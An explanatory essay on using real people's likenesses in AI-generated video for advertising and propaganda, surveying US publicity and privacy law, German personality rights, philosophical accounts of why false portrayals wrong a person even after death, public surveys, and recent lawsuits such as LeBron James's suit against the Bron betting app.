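# Using a Real Person's Likeness in AI Video for Advertising and Propaganda: The Dignity Objection and the Legal Remedies

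## Likeness, digital replicas and the two legal traditions

AI video tools can produce realistic footage of a real person, living or dead, appearing to endorse a product or political cause they never supported. In Brazil, a fraud ring used fake footage of the model Gisele Bündchen to advertise an anti-wrinkle kit. The kit did not exist, and the operation moved more than R$20 million before the arrests, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining deepfake*. In March 2022, a few weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a video circulated on social media in which President Volodymyr Zelenskyy appeared to tell Ukrainian soldiers to surrender, an order he had not given.

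Bündchen's endorsement has a market price, unlike Zelenskyy's orders, but in both videos strangers used a face that viewers already knew to deliver their own message. Both videos also did a familiar kind of harm, since one cheated buyers and the other tried to mislead an army. It is harder to say whether such a video would be wrong without that harm. The *dignity objection* is the claim that such a portrayal can wrong a person even if it costs them no money, deceives nobody and leaves their reputation intact.

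A person's *likeness* is the features by which others recognise them, such as face, body, voice and manner. A *digital replica* is a realistic computer-generated face, body or voice that viewers would take for a particular real person's. A *deepfake* is a digital replica shown doing or saying something the person did not do or say, even if the person consented. For example, a replica licensed by an actor is still a deepfake if it reads lines the actor never read.

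### How the videos are made

The oldest method is face replacement. In Rijo's description, an encoder network compresses each video frame of a face into a compact code that records pose and expression but not identity. Two decoder networks, one for the performer and one for the target, learn to rebuild each person's face from these codes. To make the fake, the operator films the performer, encodes the frames and feeds the codes to the target's decoder, which draws the target's face with the performer's expressions. Newer systems mostly use diffusion models, which learn to turn random static into a picture. By the late 2010s, a laptop and some photographs of the target were enough for a passable result. A well-known 2018 fake of Barack Obama took about 56 hours to process, but according to Rijo, comparable video now takes minutes on a consumer graphics card.

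A voice-cloning model learns the sound of a person's voice from recorded speech, sometimes only a few seconds of it, and can then read out any text in that voice.

A company that wants a reusable avatar presenter films an actor performing, normally under a contract, and trains a model on the footage. Customers then type scripts for the avatar to speak.

An AI video model trains on a huge stock of video, which may include enough footage of a famous person for the model to generate a recognisable double from a text prompt alone. For somebody unknown, the user also supplies a photograph or a short clip.

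### How Americans came to own their publicity

So only the avatar needs the person to take part. *The Right to Privacy* (Warren and Brandeis, 1890) responded to a similar change in photography. When a photograph required a sitting, the sitter had a contract with the photographer, and a court could read into it a promise not to sell extra prints. Once cameras were quick enough to photograph people unawares, there was no contract to contain such a promise. Warren and Brandeis argued that courts had to rely instead on tort law, which covers wrongs between people who have no agreement with each other.

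Warren and Brandeis reasoned from the law on private letters and diaries. Courts already stopped people from publishing these without the writer's consent, and usually explained this as a protection of property. Warren and Brandeis thought this explanation failed. Suppose a man writes in his diary that he and his wife ate dinner apart one evening. A court would forbid a stranger to publish even a summary of the entry, although the entry has no market value and a summary copies none of its wording. They concluded that the courts were really protecting an "inviolate personality", and that the same principle should protect a person's face.

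They also distinguished this right from defamation, which concerns what other people think of someone. Privacy concerns the person's own feelings and self-regard, so they argued that publishers could not defend themselves by showing that the publication was true or that they meant no harm. They were mainly thinking of gossip and genuine photographs. Privacy law has never fitted fabricated video well, because the event shown never happened and the video therefore exposes nothing private.

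The test came in *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co* (1902), a case about a flour advertisement. Abigail Roberson had sat for a photograph, and without her knowledge a milling company and a box maker printed about 25,000 copies of it under the words "Flour of the Family". The posters went up in shops, warehouses and saloons. People who recognised her jeered, and she took to her bed with what her complaint called a severe nervous shock. She sued for $15,000 and an order to stop the companies from using her picture. New York's Court of Appeals ruled against her by four votes to three.

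Chief Judge Parker's majority opinion is worth some attention, because the case comes close to the dignity objection. Roberson did not allege libel, and everyone agreed that the picture was a good one. Parker remarked that other people would have taken its use as a compliment to their beauty. He could find no precedent for a right of privacy, and he feared that a court which created one could not confine it to pictures: it would have to reach comments on a person's looks, and spoken insults too. He did allow that some advertisements, especially for medicines, might expose the person shown to ridicule, and that this could be libel. On that view the injury depends on what onlookers are likely to think. Judge Gray, dissenting, thought the humiliation itself was enough. (Roberson's illness means that the case is not a pure one. She had suffered, and the dignity objection does not depend on suffering.)

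Parker had said that the legislature could forbid such advertisements, and after a public outcry it did so in 1903. The New York statute made it both a crime and a civil wrong to use a living person's name, portrait or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. The New York Civil Rights Law's *Right of privacy* section now also covers likeness and voice, but it still applies only to "any living person" and only to advertising and trade, so the surrender video would fall outside it. Georgia's supreme court recognized a similar right without a statute in *Pavesich* (1905), a case about a life insurance advertisement. It held that using someone's picture this way violates their privacy, and that they can recover damages without proving any specific loss.

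All of these rights belonged to the person and could not be sold. In the usual account, that changed with the Second Circuit's decision in *Haelan Laboratories, Inc. v. Topps Chewing Gum, Inc.* (1953), a dispute between two companies that sold gum with baseball cards. Haelan had exclusive contracts to use certain players' photographs, and Topps had signed some of the same players. Topps argued that a player's only interest in his picture was a personal right not to have his feelings hurt, so he could promise not to sue Haelan but could not give it a right to enforce against a rival.

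Judge Jerome Frank, writing for the majority, disagreed. He held that a man has, besides a right of privacy, a right in the "publicity value" of his photograph, and can grant it exclusively to someone else. Frank called this a right of publicity. He pointed out that many actors and ballplayers are not hurt by seeing their faces in advertisements and would be sorry to lose the fees, which depend on being able to shut out other advertisers. He thought it immaterial whether the right was called "property."

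The legal scholar Jennifer Rothman thinks most of this story is mistaken. In *The Right of Publicity's Intellectual Property Turn* (2019), she shows from the court file that no player was a party to the case and that neither version of the complaint contained a privacy or publicity claim. Famous people could already recover damages under privacy law and had done so for decades. The actor Felicite Skiff Riddle, for example, recovered $3,000 in 1908. New York's highest court later rejected a separate judge-made right of publicity. The evidence for Rothman's reading looks strong, but the conventional version had by then shaped how courts and scholars across the country understood the right.

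The older privacy right could not be transferred, and Rothman counts that in its favour. Someone who signs a transferable right to their likeness over to a company may have no say in what their face later advertises, and the company gains a legal claim to decide.

### Image and honour as parts of the person

Warren and Brandeis noted that Roman law, unlike the common law, gave a remedy for insult and for the deliberate violation of a person's honour. Many civil-law countries, whose private law rests on codes in the Roman tradition, now recognise *personality rights*. These protect a person's image, name, voice and honour because they belong to the person, whether or not they have commercial value. India has developed its own version of these rights.

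In Germany, for example, section 22 of the 1907 image law, the *Gesetz betreffend das Urheberrecht an Werken der bildenden Künste und der Photographie*, allows people to distribute or publicly display a portrait only with the consent of the person portrayed. This reverses Parker's starting point, because whoever uses the picture has to show permission and the person in it need not show damage. In 1910 the airship pioneer Count Zeppelin stopped a business from registering his name and portrait as a trade mark. Beverley-Smith, Ohly and Lucas-Schloetter (2009), in *German law*, contrast the sympathy of German judges in such cases with the ambivalence of English ones. In an English case of 1898, the owner of a drink called Sallyco had advertised, more or less truthfully, that a Dr Dockrell found it good for his gout. Dockrell had not agreed to this, but the court refused to stop the advertising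 because he had to show injury to his reputation or property.

After the Second World War, German judges went further and developed a general right of personality from the new constitution, whose first article protects human dignity. The civil code allowed damages for non-financial harm only where a statute said so, but in 1958 the Federal Court of Justice awarded them anyway to an amateur show rider whose picture a manufacturer had put on posters for a supposed potency drug. The facts of *Princess Soraya* (1973) are closer still to those of a deepfake case. A publisher had printed an invented interview with the former wife of the Shah of Iran, and the Constitutional Court upheld her award of damages. The German courts reasoned that the personality right would often have no adequate remedy if victims could recover only for financial loss.

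Both American and German law protect the person as well as the commercial value of a likeness. *Pavesich* is a case about the person, and in the *Marlene Dietrich Case* (1999) Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) held that the personality right protects commercial interests as well as non-material ones. It also held that a person whose commercial interests someone has culpably infringed can claim compensation, however mild the intrusion. The two traditions differ in which interest needs a special argument. An American plaintiff whose face has commercial value has an easy claim, while one who only objects to being used may have to look for one. German law recognized that personal objection first and extended protection to commercial interests later.

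### Which claims a person has, and which survive death

A living person who finds a replica of themselves online has roughly five kinds of claim to consider:

- The right of publicity, mainly a matter of US state law, lets people stop or charge for the commercial use of their name, likeness or voice.
- Privacy law protects people against certain kinds of unwanted exposure, and in many US states against "false light", meaning publicity that gives a highly offensive false impression of them.
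- Defamation law gives a remedy for false statements that damage a person's reputation.
- False endorsement, under US trademark law, is a misleading suggestion that a person sponsors or approves a product.
- Data protection law, above all in Europe, treats an identifiable face or voice as personal data, which others may process only on a lawful ground such as consent.

Bündchen could plausibly use most of these claims if she could find the fraudsters. Zelenskyy's position is worse because the video wasn't selling anything, which rules out false endorsement and most publicity claims. *Is This Real?*, by the law firm Wiley Rein (2026), notes that American states have begun to address faked candidates and political advertising in separate statutes.

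Most of the remaining protections end at death. Under the common-law rule, a personal claim dies with the person, while property passes to the heirs. Courts treat privacy claims as personal, reasoning that they protect feelings and the dead have none. They treat defamation in much the same way. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also excludes the dead, although member states may add their own rules.

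In an early example involving a political cause, a group planned in the 1890s to exhibit a statue of the late Mary Schuyler as "Woman as the Philanthropist", paired with one of the suffragist Susan B. Anthony. Schuyler's nephew sued, not for a fee, but because he said she had disapproved of Anthony's principles and would have hated the association. New York's highest court held in 1895 that any right of privacy Schuyler had possessed ended with her death. Four years later, a Michigan widow failed to get her husband's name and portrait removed from a cigar maker's boxes. The court added that he could not have stopped their use even if he had been alive.

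The right of publicity escaped the rule that privacy claims end at death because it resembled property. In *Postmortem Privacy*, Allen and Rothman (2024) trace the change to 1977, when the US Supreme Court compared the right to patents and copyrights, and Elvis Presley's death put a great deal of money at stake. That year the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, accepted that claims over the use of a name or likeness might survive death, but kept the old rule for other privacy claims. Not every court followed at once. According to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining right of publicity*, California's supreme court ruled in 1979 that the rights of Bela Lugosi, the star of *Dracula*, had died with him. The legislature later changed the law.

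The rule also has more exceptions than the textbooks suggest. Allen and Rothman collect cases in which relatives won damages over photographs of a body. In one, Vanessa Bryant recovered roughly $30 million after pictures circulated from the crash that killed her husband, the basketball player Kobe Bryant, and their daughter. But courts mostly treat these as injuries to the living family, and the successful cases are about corpses and the moments around a death. Families who object to a false portrayal do much worse. When the daughters of a drowned ship's captain sued over his depiction in a Hollywood film, a federal appeals court said such a claim might be possible in principle but found the film not outrageous enough.

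German law gives relatives more legal protection. For ten years after a death, section 22 requires their consent before anyone publishes the person's portrait. In December 1999, in a case about Marlene Dietrich, the Federal Court of Justice gave heirs compensation for commercial uses for the first time (Griese, 2000, *Federal Supreme Court Increases Protection of Posthumous Personality Rights in Advertising*). The producer of a musical about Dietrich had let a carmaker release a "Marlene" model and a cosmetics firm advertise with her portrait.

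In the United States, the right most likely to outlast a person is the one that treats their likeness as an asset, and it may belong to a company with no personal connection to them. Allen and Rothman think this is backwards. They would extend protection after death to everyone, famous or not, so that survivors could limit the commercial use of the dead. The present rules instead encourage companies to build up portfolios of dead celebrities' likenesses and sell them.

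## Why a false portrayal can wrong a person's dignity

Abigail Roberson's illness made her case an imperfect test of the dignity objection, and most real deepfakes are worse tests because they involve fraud or an unpaid fee. An invented case can leave out all three. In this one, a woman campaigns against eating meat for forty years and dies without leaving instructions about her likeness. A sausage company then makes an AI video in which she bites into one of its sausages and recommends the brand in a clone of her voice. A label identifying the video as AI-generated stays on the screen throughout. Her two children, who inherited her estate, approve the script and accept a fee.

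Nobody who reads the label will buy the sausages because they think she changed her mind, and the company has paid her estate. If viewers also think no less of her, because they know she had no part in the ad, a lawyer would find no fraud, unpaid use or defamation. Many people will still feel that the company has wronged her, and philosophers and lawyers have explained that feeling in several ways.

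### Use and refusal

Immanuel Kant held in 1785 that we must never treat a person merely as a means, but always also as an end. A passenger uses a bus driver as a means of getting to work but does not wrong her, because she has agreed to the job for reasons of her own. It is wrong to use a person for a purpose she has not adopted and had no chance to reject. The sausage company seems to do this. It wants the campaigner's face because of what she did with her life, and it uses her face to promote the trade she opposed. The researchers Divon and Pentzold call this "spectral labor". According to AlphaGalileo's *Artificially Alive*, which summarises their idea, the makers of such systems extract and sell what the dead left behind, and the dead cannot refuse.

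Kant's principle seems too broad to settle the matter by itself. A biographer or a history teacher also uses a dead woman for a purpose she never adopted, so something else has to explain why the advertisement is worse.

In 1964 the legal philosopher Edward Bloustein argued that the four wrongs grouped under "privacy" are all injuries to dignity: intruding on someone's seclusion, disclosing embarrassing private facts, placing someone in a false light, and appropriating a name or likeness for one's own advantage. He was answering William Prosser, the leading American scholar of tort law, who had argued in 1960 that these were separate wrongs. Prosser thought that they damaged different interests, and that the last one damaged something close to property. But most people's faces have no market price, so an advertiser who uses a stranger's photograph usually deprives them of nothing they could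 have sold. The advertiser does make them part of somebody else's trade against their will. Bloustein thought this degrading in itself, and he could point to *Pavesich*, where the Georgia court had compared the man in the insurance advertisement to a slave.

Bloustein's argument partly fits the sausage video. His complaint was not about money, so the children's fee doesn't answer it. But he was writing about people whose will an advertiser had overridden, and the campaigner no longer has a will to override, only the record she left of her views.

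De Ruiter's main question in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (2021) is whether the person would object to how the footage represents them. De Ruiter starts from Kant's theory but thinks it is incomplete, because it locates the person in the mind and the will and so cannot explain why a fake *face* should matter so much. To complete it, de Ruiter draws on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that people are their bodies rather than having them. Other people know us by our faces and voices, and we find it hard to disown footage that shows our face or uses our voice. One woman who discovered her face in a faked pornographic video described desperately wanting to say "That's not me!"

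De Ruiter concludes that people have a limited right to "digital self-representation". Others may still describe us as they please, but they may not manipulate the data of our faces and voices to make highly realistic footage that shows us in ways we would object to. De Ruiter also considers whether the footage deceives anyone and what its maker intended, so labelling it as AI-generated removes the complaint about deception but not the others.

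This explains the example fairly directly, because forty years of campaigning is very strong evidence that the campaigner would probably have refused. It also gives a sensible result if the product changes. If a lentil company had made the video, the campaigner might have been delighted, and de Ruiter would find little or nothing wrong with it.

The children's approval raises a harder problem. De Ruiter says in a footnote that the makers of a deepfake of a dead person should ask the next of kin, who are best placed to judge whether the project fits the person's wishes. The painter Salvador Dalí had no surviving relatives, so the Dalí Foundation in Spain approved the AI Dalí that greets visitors at a museum in Florida. De Ruiter treats the case differently if the person refused while alive, as the actor Robin Williams did in a will that barred commercial use of his image and voice for 25 years.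 On this reasoning, relatives' approval matters as evidence of what the dead person wanted. The approval of the campaigner's children is weak evidence, because the company pays them only if they say yes and their mother's whole career suggests she would have refused.

### The denial she cannot make

A living campaigner would have a further grievance, because she would have to respond. Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, call this "illocutionary harm", after the philosophical term for an act performed by speaking, such as promising or denying. They retell an old and probably untrue story in which Lyndon Johnson ordered an aide to spread a rumour that an opponent had sex with pigs. The aide protested that nobody would believe it. Johnson knew that, but he wanted to make the opponent deny it.

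Rini and Cohen imagine the same trick with a deepfake. Most people realise the video is fake, but comedians joke about it and reporters ask coded questions until the politician calls a press conference to deny it. Even if everyone believes him at once, they argue, whoever made the video has wronged him as a speaker by forcing him to say something he never wished to say. A deepfake can do this harm even when its content is true. If one showed a closeted actress announcing that she was gay, she would have to confirm it or lie.

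The label would only partly protect a living campaigner from being pressed to respond, since journalists would still want to know what she thought of the advertisement. The dead campaigner can't be pressed into a denial. Her old colleagues may end up issuing one, but that burden falls on them. Her own position may be worse than the living campaigner's because she can't answer at all, but the objection is then that someone else has spoken in her place, not that she has been compelled to speak.

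The philosophers Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins (2023) look instead at a person's social identity, roughly who they are to other people. We all have an interest in managing our own relations with friends, colleagues and strangers, and anyone who deliberately spreads a false representation of us interferes with that. Story and Jenkins worry particularly about realistic video because viewers find it hard to doubt. But they think a clip that puts Jim Carrey's face on Tobey Maguire's Spider-Man does no harm, because nothing socially significant depends on it.

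This explanation is weaker in the sausage case because the video is labelled and the campaigner is dead. Viewers who know the video is fake will mostly think of her as they did before, although images can stick in the mind even when people disbelieve them. She also has no relationships left to manage. Story and Jenkins conclude that the wrongness of deepfake pornography of the dead depends on how long ago the person died. That makes sense if a social identity lives on in other people's memories and fades with them. It would also mean that the sausage company does some wrong now but would do almost none if it made the same video two hundred years later.

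### Authority over one's own performances

The philosopher Carl Öhman imagines someone making a pornographic deepfake from pictures a woman has posted of herself, using technology that guarantees no one else, including her, will ever find out. He thinks most people will say that the maker still does something wrong. No one has compelled her to speak, and her social identity is unaffected. Kirkpatrick (2026) argues in *Deepfakes at face value* that de Ruiter's theory also fails here, because it explains only why people should not spread such a video, not why making it is wrong.

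Kirkpatrick compares the case to a trespasser who walks through your house, damages nothing and leaves no trace. The trespasser has not harmed you but has ignored your authority to decide who comes in. Philosophers call this a *bare wronging*, meaning a wrong that sets back none of the victim's other interests. Kirkpatrick argues that people have a similar authority over the use of their faces and voices to create new performances, based on their interest in being the only author of what appears to be their own act.

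In a second case, the objection doesn't depend on falsehood. A pornographic actor has performed a scene that is on sale with the actor's consent. Somebody hires a body double to copy it frame by frame, then adds the actor's face by computer. Viewers of the copy learn nothing false or new about the actor. Kirkpatrick thinks the actor still has a complaint, and supports this with an analogy to a forged cheque. A owes B £50. Before A can pay, B steals A's chequebook, forges the signature on a cheque for exactly £50 and cashes it. B has received only what he was owed, but he has wronged A, because authorising the payment was up to A.

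Kirkpatrick's account is the clearest available explanation of why a label does not make the sausage video acceptable, since a forgery is still a forgery after the forger admits it. The label addresses the risk that viewers will be fooled, which is only part of the objection. Kirkpatrick's view is also stricter than de Ruiter's. Under it, the lentil advertisement is also wrong unless someone with the authority to give permission has done so.

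Kirkpatrick concedes that some readers won't share the intuition about the secret deepfake, calls the result a stalemate, and offers the theory mainly to those who do share it. The theory has a bigger gap when applied to the dead. Kirkpatrick lists the "revival" of dead actors among the acceptable uses, provided the makers have the relevant permissions, but doesn't say who can grant them. If heirs inherit the authority to grant permission, the campaigner's children have authorised the video and nothing is left to object to. If that authority ends at death, the company never needed to ask. Anyone who thinks the sausage video is wrong needs a position between these two.

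### Why an endorsement is different

Most faked footage attributes an action to someone, such as walking or dancing, but a faked endorsement attributes a commitment. Someone who recommends a product gives other people a reason to rely on her judgement, and they can fairly hold it against her if the product is bad or if she turns out to despise it. The same is true of someone who backs a candidate or a war. People earn the standing to make such commitments over many years, partly by refusing to endorse other things. A vegan campaigner's face is valuable to a sausage company largely because she would never have agreed to its use.

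Nobody can make a commitment for someone else without that person's authority. The forged cheque helps here in a way that Kirkpatrick does not pursue. When a woman dies, her executor may pay her debts out of her money, but signs as executor. The executor may not write the cheque in her handwriting as if she were paying, even if the debt is genuine and every heir agrees. Similarly, the campaigner's children can recommend sausages themselves and mention whose children they are. They can also let a publisher put her photograph on a biography. But her opinions were not part of the estate, so they cannot make *her* recommend sausages. Heirs may therefore control many uses of a likeness and still have no power over first-person endorsements, a solution that Kirkpatrick's theory lacked.

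The company will answer that, with the label on screen, nobody attributes any commitment to her, and the video is no more than a puppet show. There is something in this. The label does make the wrong smaller, because viewers form no false belief about where she stood. But the company still has her figure go through the motions of vouching, and it chose her figure over an unknown actor's because hers carries weight with the audience. If the label really stripped that weight away, the fee would be hard to explain. (The company might be paying for the joke. Then the video starts to look like satire, which raises separate questions.)

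The bioethicists Spitale and Germani (2025) note in *The Making of Digital Ghosts* that someone might be content for her family to read her diary after her death but object to an AI system turning it into new statements in her name. They mention two possible safeguards against digital "puppetry" of the dead: confining a replica to words the person recorded, or giving the family a veto. Only the first would stop the sausage video, since the campaigner's family is in favour of it.

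Families sometimes make these portrayals out of love. Joaquin Oliver died in the 2018 school shooting at Parkland, Florida, and his parents, who campaign for gun control, had an AI recreation of him made. The journalist Jim Acosta interviewed it publicly in 2025. The same year, as Spitale and Germani recount, an Arizona court watched an AI avatar of Christopher Pelkey, who was killed in a road-rage shooting, speak words of forgiveness to the man who shot him. His family wanted him to speak for himself, and they may well have been right about what he would have said. But forgiveness, like endorsement, has to come from the person himself, and Pelkey had not given it. These cases are far more sympathetic than the sausage advertisement, but they raise the same difficulty.

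### Whether anyone is left to wrong

All this assumes that a company can still wrong a campaigner who has died. The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because everything good or bad for us lies in sensation and death ends sensation. He added that death is not present while we exist, and that we no longer exist once it is present. Applied to the video, his reasoning gives two objections. The campaigner can't feel anything about the video, and no longer exists to be affected by it.

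The point about feeling is easier to resist. A man whose friends secretly betray him suffers a misfortune even if he never finds out, and Öhman's example of an undiscoverable deepfake relies on the same idea. The point about existence is harder to resist, because the betrayed man at least exists.

George Pitcher replied to it in 1984 by distinguishing two meanings of "the dead woman". The phrase can mean the corpse, which nobody can harm, or the woman as she was when alive, whom we describe when we say that she was funny. Pitcher argued that events after her death can harm the living woman by making something true of her. He denied that this involves later events causing earlier ones. If the world blew up during the term of the president after Ronald Reagan, it would have been true throughout Reagan's term that he was the second-to-last president, even though the explosion would have caused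 nothing during that term.

Joel Feinberg adopted this answer in *Harm to Others*, published the same year, and combined it with a theory of harm. In Feinberg's view, to harm someone is to set back one of their interests, and some interests extend beyond a person's own life and experience. Parents, for example, want their children to do well even after the parents die. The campaigner wanted people to stop eating meat, and presumably wanted her name to stay associated with that cause. By portraying her as a saleswoman, the company defeats that interest. On Feinberg's account, it was already true while she was alive that this interest would be defeated, though nobody could have known it.

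Critics find it odd to say that an advertisement harmed a woman who was giving speeches decades before anyone filmed it. The theory also cannot count every unfulfilled wish as a harm, because people want all sorts of things to happen after their deaths. It is most convincing for aims around which a person organised their life, so it protects the campaigner much better than it would protect someone who merely found sausages distasteful.

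Epicurus was also arguing about harm, while the dignity objection concerns wrongs. If Kirkpatrick is right that there are wrongs without harm, it doesn't matter that the dead campaigner feels nothing. A wrong still needs a victim, and on Pitcher's account that can be the campaigner as she was when alive. Kant thought that a slanderer could wrong a man long dead, and German courts hold that the duty to respect a person's dignity does not end at death.

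Those who find this too strange can say that the wrong is done to the living, most obviously to relatives. Fans of the late Chinese singer Qiao Renliang made an AI avatar of him without asking his parents, who were outraged and said it "exposed scars". Martin Luther King Jr.'s family has also complained about AI videos of him. But the campaigner's children are content with their fee. Her friends and followers may be upset, yet the video would seem no more acceptable if they had all died too.

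The public may instead be the one wronged. *Making AI Dead Facsimiles Raises Ethical Quandaries*, an essay in Religion Unplugged, argues that political use of the dead manipulates audiences through their emotions even when the cause matches the dead person's views. Everyone now alive also has some interest in knowing that their heirs cannot reverse their life's commitments for a fee, and we honour wills for a similar reason. This argument requires no theory about the dead and might be enough to justify a law. But it treats the campaigner only as an example of a practice that worries other people. Most people who dislike the video think the company did something to *her*, and Pitcher's reply preserves that thought, unlike the argument from wills.

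### Vagueness, satire and history

The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in 2003 that dignity is a useless concept. She said appeals to dignity either restate other principles, chiefly respect for persons and their autonomy, or are slogans that add nothing. She applied this to medical students who practise procedures on people who have just died. She thought autonomy could not be at stake there because a corpse has none, though relatives' feelings might be.

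Much of Macklin's criticism can be accepted. The objection to the sausage video doesn't depend on the word "dignity". The company used a woman's likeness to endorse something she had spent her life opposing, and nobody had authority from her to allow it. De Ruiter's argument also rests on what the person would refuse, and Kirkpatrick's on authority. Autonomy can even cover the treatment of a corpse, because people decide while alive what should happen after their death, as they do when they make a will. Macklin's criticism is harder to answer in practice. De Ruiter and Kirkpatrick disagree about the lentil advertisement, and a judge told only to protect dignity would not know whether to stop it. Indian and German courts treat dignity as a constitutional value, but they have to supply the detail themselves.

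The other common worry is that the objection would suppress satire and history, since few politicians consent to their caricatures. Kirkpatrick replies by distinguishing depiction from simulation. A cartoonist who draws a politician, or a hobbyist who paints a celebrity from a photograph, interprets the subject through their own skill and makes a work *about* that person. A deepfake tool processes the subject's face or voice into what looks like the subject's own performance. Kirkpatrick would let a cartoonist draw the campaigner gorging on sausages but would forbid a deepfake video of the same scene.

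This protects traditional satire, but the distinction seems to depend more on the technique than on the result. An AI tool can turn photographs of the campaigner into a crude cartoon, and a gifted impressionist in heavy make-up can fake her endorsement without machine learning. The distinction also restricts some valuable work. In 2018, to warn people about deepfakes, BuzzFeed released one in which Barack Obama appeared to insult Donald Trump, until a split screen revealed that the comedian Jordan Peele was speaking. On Kirkpatrick's view, such a video needs Obama's permission.

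It may be better to ask who the audience thinks is making the claim. When a satirist shows the campaigner secretly eating a sausage, the accusation of hypocrisy is the satirist's own, and the satirist can take the blame if it is unfair. An advertiser wants the recommendation to appear to come from her. Some cases will be borderline, such as a sausage company that says it was only joking. Story and Jenkins call the wrong of distributing deepfake pornography *pro tanto*, which means that it counts against the act but that weightier reasons can override it. If we treat other fakes the same way, a labelled one that makes a serious political point has a good deal to set against the wrong, while one that sells sausages has very little.

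In 2018 the speech company CereProc synthesised John F. Kennedy's voice delivering the speech he was due to give in Dallas on the day he was shot. The makers of a 2021 documentary about the chef Anthony Bourdain had a synthetic copy of his voice read words he had written, and his former wife objected that he had not consented. In both cases the words belonged to the dead man and only the performance was new. Kirkpatrick's reasoning about the forged cheque counts against both recordings. An objection based on commitment applies to them much less, at least if the makers are open about what they did, because neither recording attributes to the man an opinion he did not hold.

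### What people say they would accept

Much of this argument rests on intuitions, so it matters how widely people share them. In August 2023, the legal scholar Masaki Iwasaki ran a survey experiment with 222 adults in the United States. They read about Catherine, a woman in her twenties who dies in a car accident. Her grieving friends consider using a company that recreates dead people as "virtual androids" from their texts, recordings and pictures. Nobody knows what Catherine would have wanted. At this stage, 11% of respondents called the plan socially acceptable. The figure rose to 27% when Iwasaki added that Catherine's parents had agreed.

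Iwasaki then told each respondent, at random, that Catherine had either consented to this during her life or refused. Of those told she had consented, 58% found the plan acceptable, compared with 3% of those told she had refused. When respondents imagined themselves in Catherine's place, 59% opposed their own recreation and 28% agreed to it. Iwasaki tentatively concluded that the law should forbid digital resurrection unless the person had opted in.

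The sample was small, and the experiment had no control group that wasn't told Catherine's wishes. Still, the gap between 58% and 3% is very large. The parents' agreement also had much less effect than Catherine's own, which fits the idea that relatives can't fully speak for her on a decision that was hers to make. But the scenario involved a private android for mourning friends, with no product, audience or fee, so the results apply only indirectly to the sausage advertisement.

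Opinion about public uses seems similar. In Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds* (2025), 84% of respondents agreed that people should be protected from AI replicas of their voice and likeness made without permission. The question was about people in general and did not cover cases where an heir gives permission.

*Governing Generative AI Beyond the Grave*, by the law professors Arbel and Lopez (2025), comes closest to the invented case. In their nationwide American survey, the public broadly supported memorial and educational uses of a dead person's likeness under the family's control, but overwhelmingly rejected commercial and political uses, even by relatives. Arbel and Lopez propose that probate courts, which deal with the estates of the dead, should presume that families may make a memorial or a teaching aid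 unless there is evidence against it, and should require the dead person's explicit consent for any other use. Under that rule, the children's signature would not be enough for the sausage company.

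## Fake celebrity endorsements and the US right of publicity

An American lawyer would have almost no grounds to sue the sausage company in the invented case, but the basketball player LeBron James has plenty of grounds to sue the makers of Bron, an AI app for researching sports bets. He sued them on 17 November 2026 in the federal court in Manhattan. The Associated Press report in The Akron Legal News says he accuses them of deliberately violating his publicity rights and his trademarks.

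"Bron" is James's nickname. According to the complaint, the app's developer, PlayVision, ran an advertisement that month in which an AI-generated man with James's tattoos and voice, wearing a number 23 jersey, sat in a locker room and scrolled through the app. EconoTimes' *LeBron James Sues PlayVision Over AI Ad Allegedly Using His Likeness* (2026) reports the complaint's claim that the clip drew about a million views on X in its first day. James's lawyers sent a cease-and-desist letter on 5 November. PlayVision then took the advertisement off its own accounts and promised to rename the app, but other people's reposts stayed up. Luka Dončić, a former teammate who also appeared in the clip, sent his own letter, according to Inquisitr's *LeBron James sues Bron over 'willful, bad-faith tactic' using his AI likeness* (2026).

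James wants a court order, the money the defendants have made, the fair market value of the use of his name, and punitive damages. His lawyers say he usually commands tens of millions of dollars for an endorsement and already has an exclusive deal with Polymarket, a prediction market. Apart from fees, they complain that the clip made him appear to consider breaking the rules of his own sport, because the figure was looking through bets on NBA players and NBA rules forbid him to bet on NBA games. These are still allegations. PlayVision's founders did not immediately answer reporters' questions, and no ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

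Molly Tranchin's case is more awkward because she had agreed to advertise the product. Tranchin, a Dallas influencer with about 400,000 followers, had been a paid ambassador for the underwear brand EBY since May 2024. She delivered a video in October 2025 and alleges that EBY used AI to alter it so that her breasts appeared to show through a sheer bralette, then posted it. The Fashion Law's *What Happens When a Brand Uses AI to “Alter” Influencer Content?* (2026) adds that EBY could publish through her Instagram account, so her followers saw the video as though she had posted it. She says in her complaint that the company "disempowered and humiliated" her (quoted in Casady, *Dallas Influencer Sues Over Apparel Company’s Deepfake, Partially Nude Instagram Post*, 2026). She sued in federal court in San Francisco on 9 June 2026, and the court set a first case management conference for September.

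Tom Hanks had nobody obvious to sue when he warned his Instagram followers in autumn 2023 about a video promoting "some dental plan with an AI version of me". Ronald and Guy reported in *Tom Hanks says dental plan video uses ‘AI version of me’* that CNN could not verify what the advertisement contained. The YouTuber MrBeast complained of a similar fake the same week, and Fortune (2023) reported that TikTok said it had removed that advertisement and the account behind it within hours.

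### What the plaintiff has to prove

Each state has its own version of the right of publicity. California's version matters because EBY faces suit there and PlayVision is based there. James sued in New York, but New York courts have often applied the law of the plaintiff's home state to right of publicity claims, so the parties may argue over which state's law governs his claim.

Under California's judge-made right of publicity, a plaintiff must show that the defendant used their identity without consent, gained some advantage from it, and caused an injury. California also has a statute, and Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3344* gives the text in force since January 2026. It forbids anyone to *knowingly* use another person's "name, voice, signature, photograph, or likeness" on products or in advertising without prior consent. The statute does not mention digital replicas, but a convincing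 AI face should easily count as a likeness.

The law is harder to apply to voices. In 1985 Ford's advertising agency asked Bette Midler to sing in a commercial, and when her agent refused, it hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that "voice" in the statute meant a person's actual voice, but it let her sue under the judge-made right. A voice clone falls between a recording and an imitation, so a careful plaintiff will plead both the statutory and the judge-made claim.

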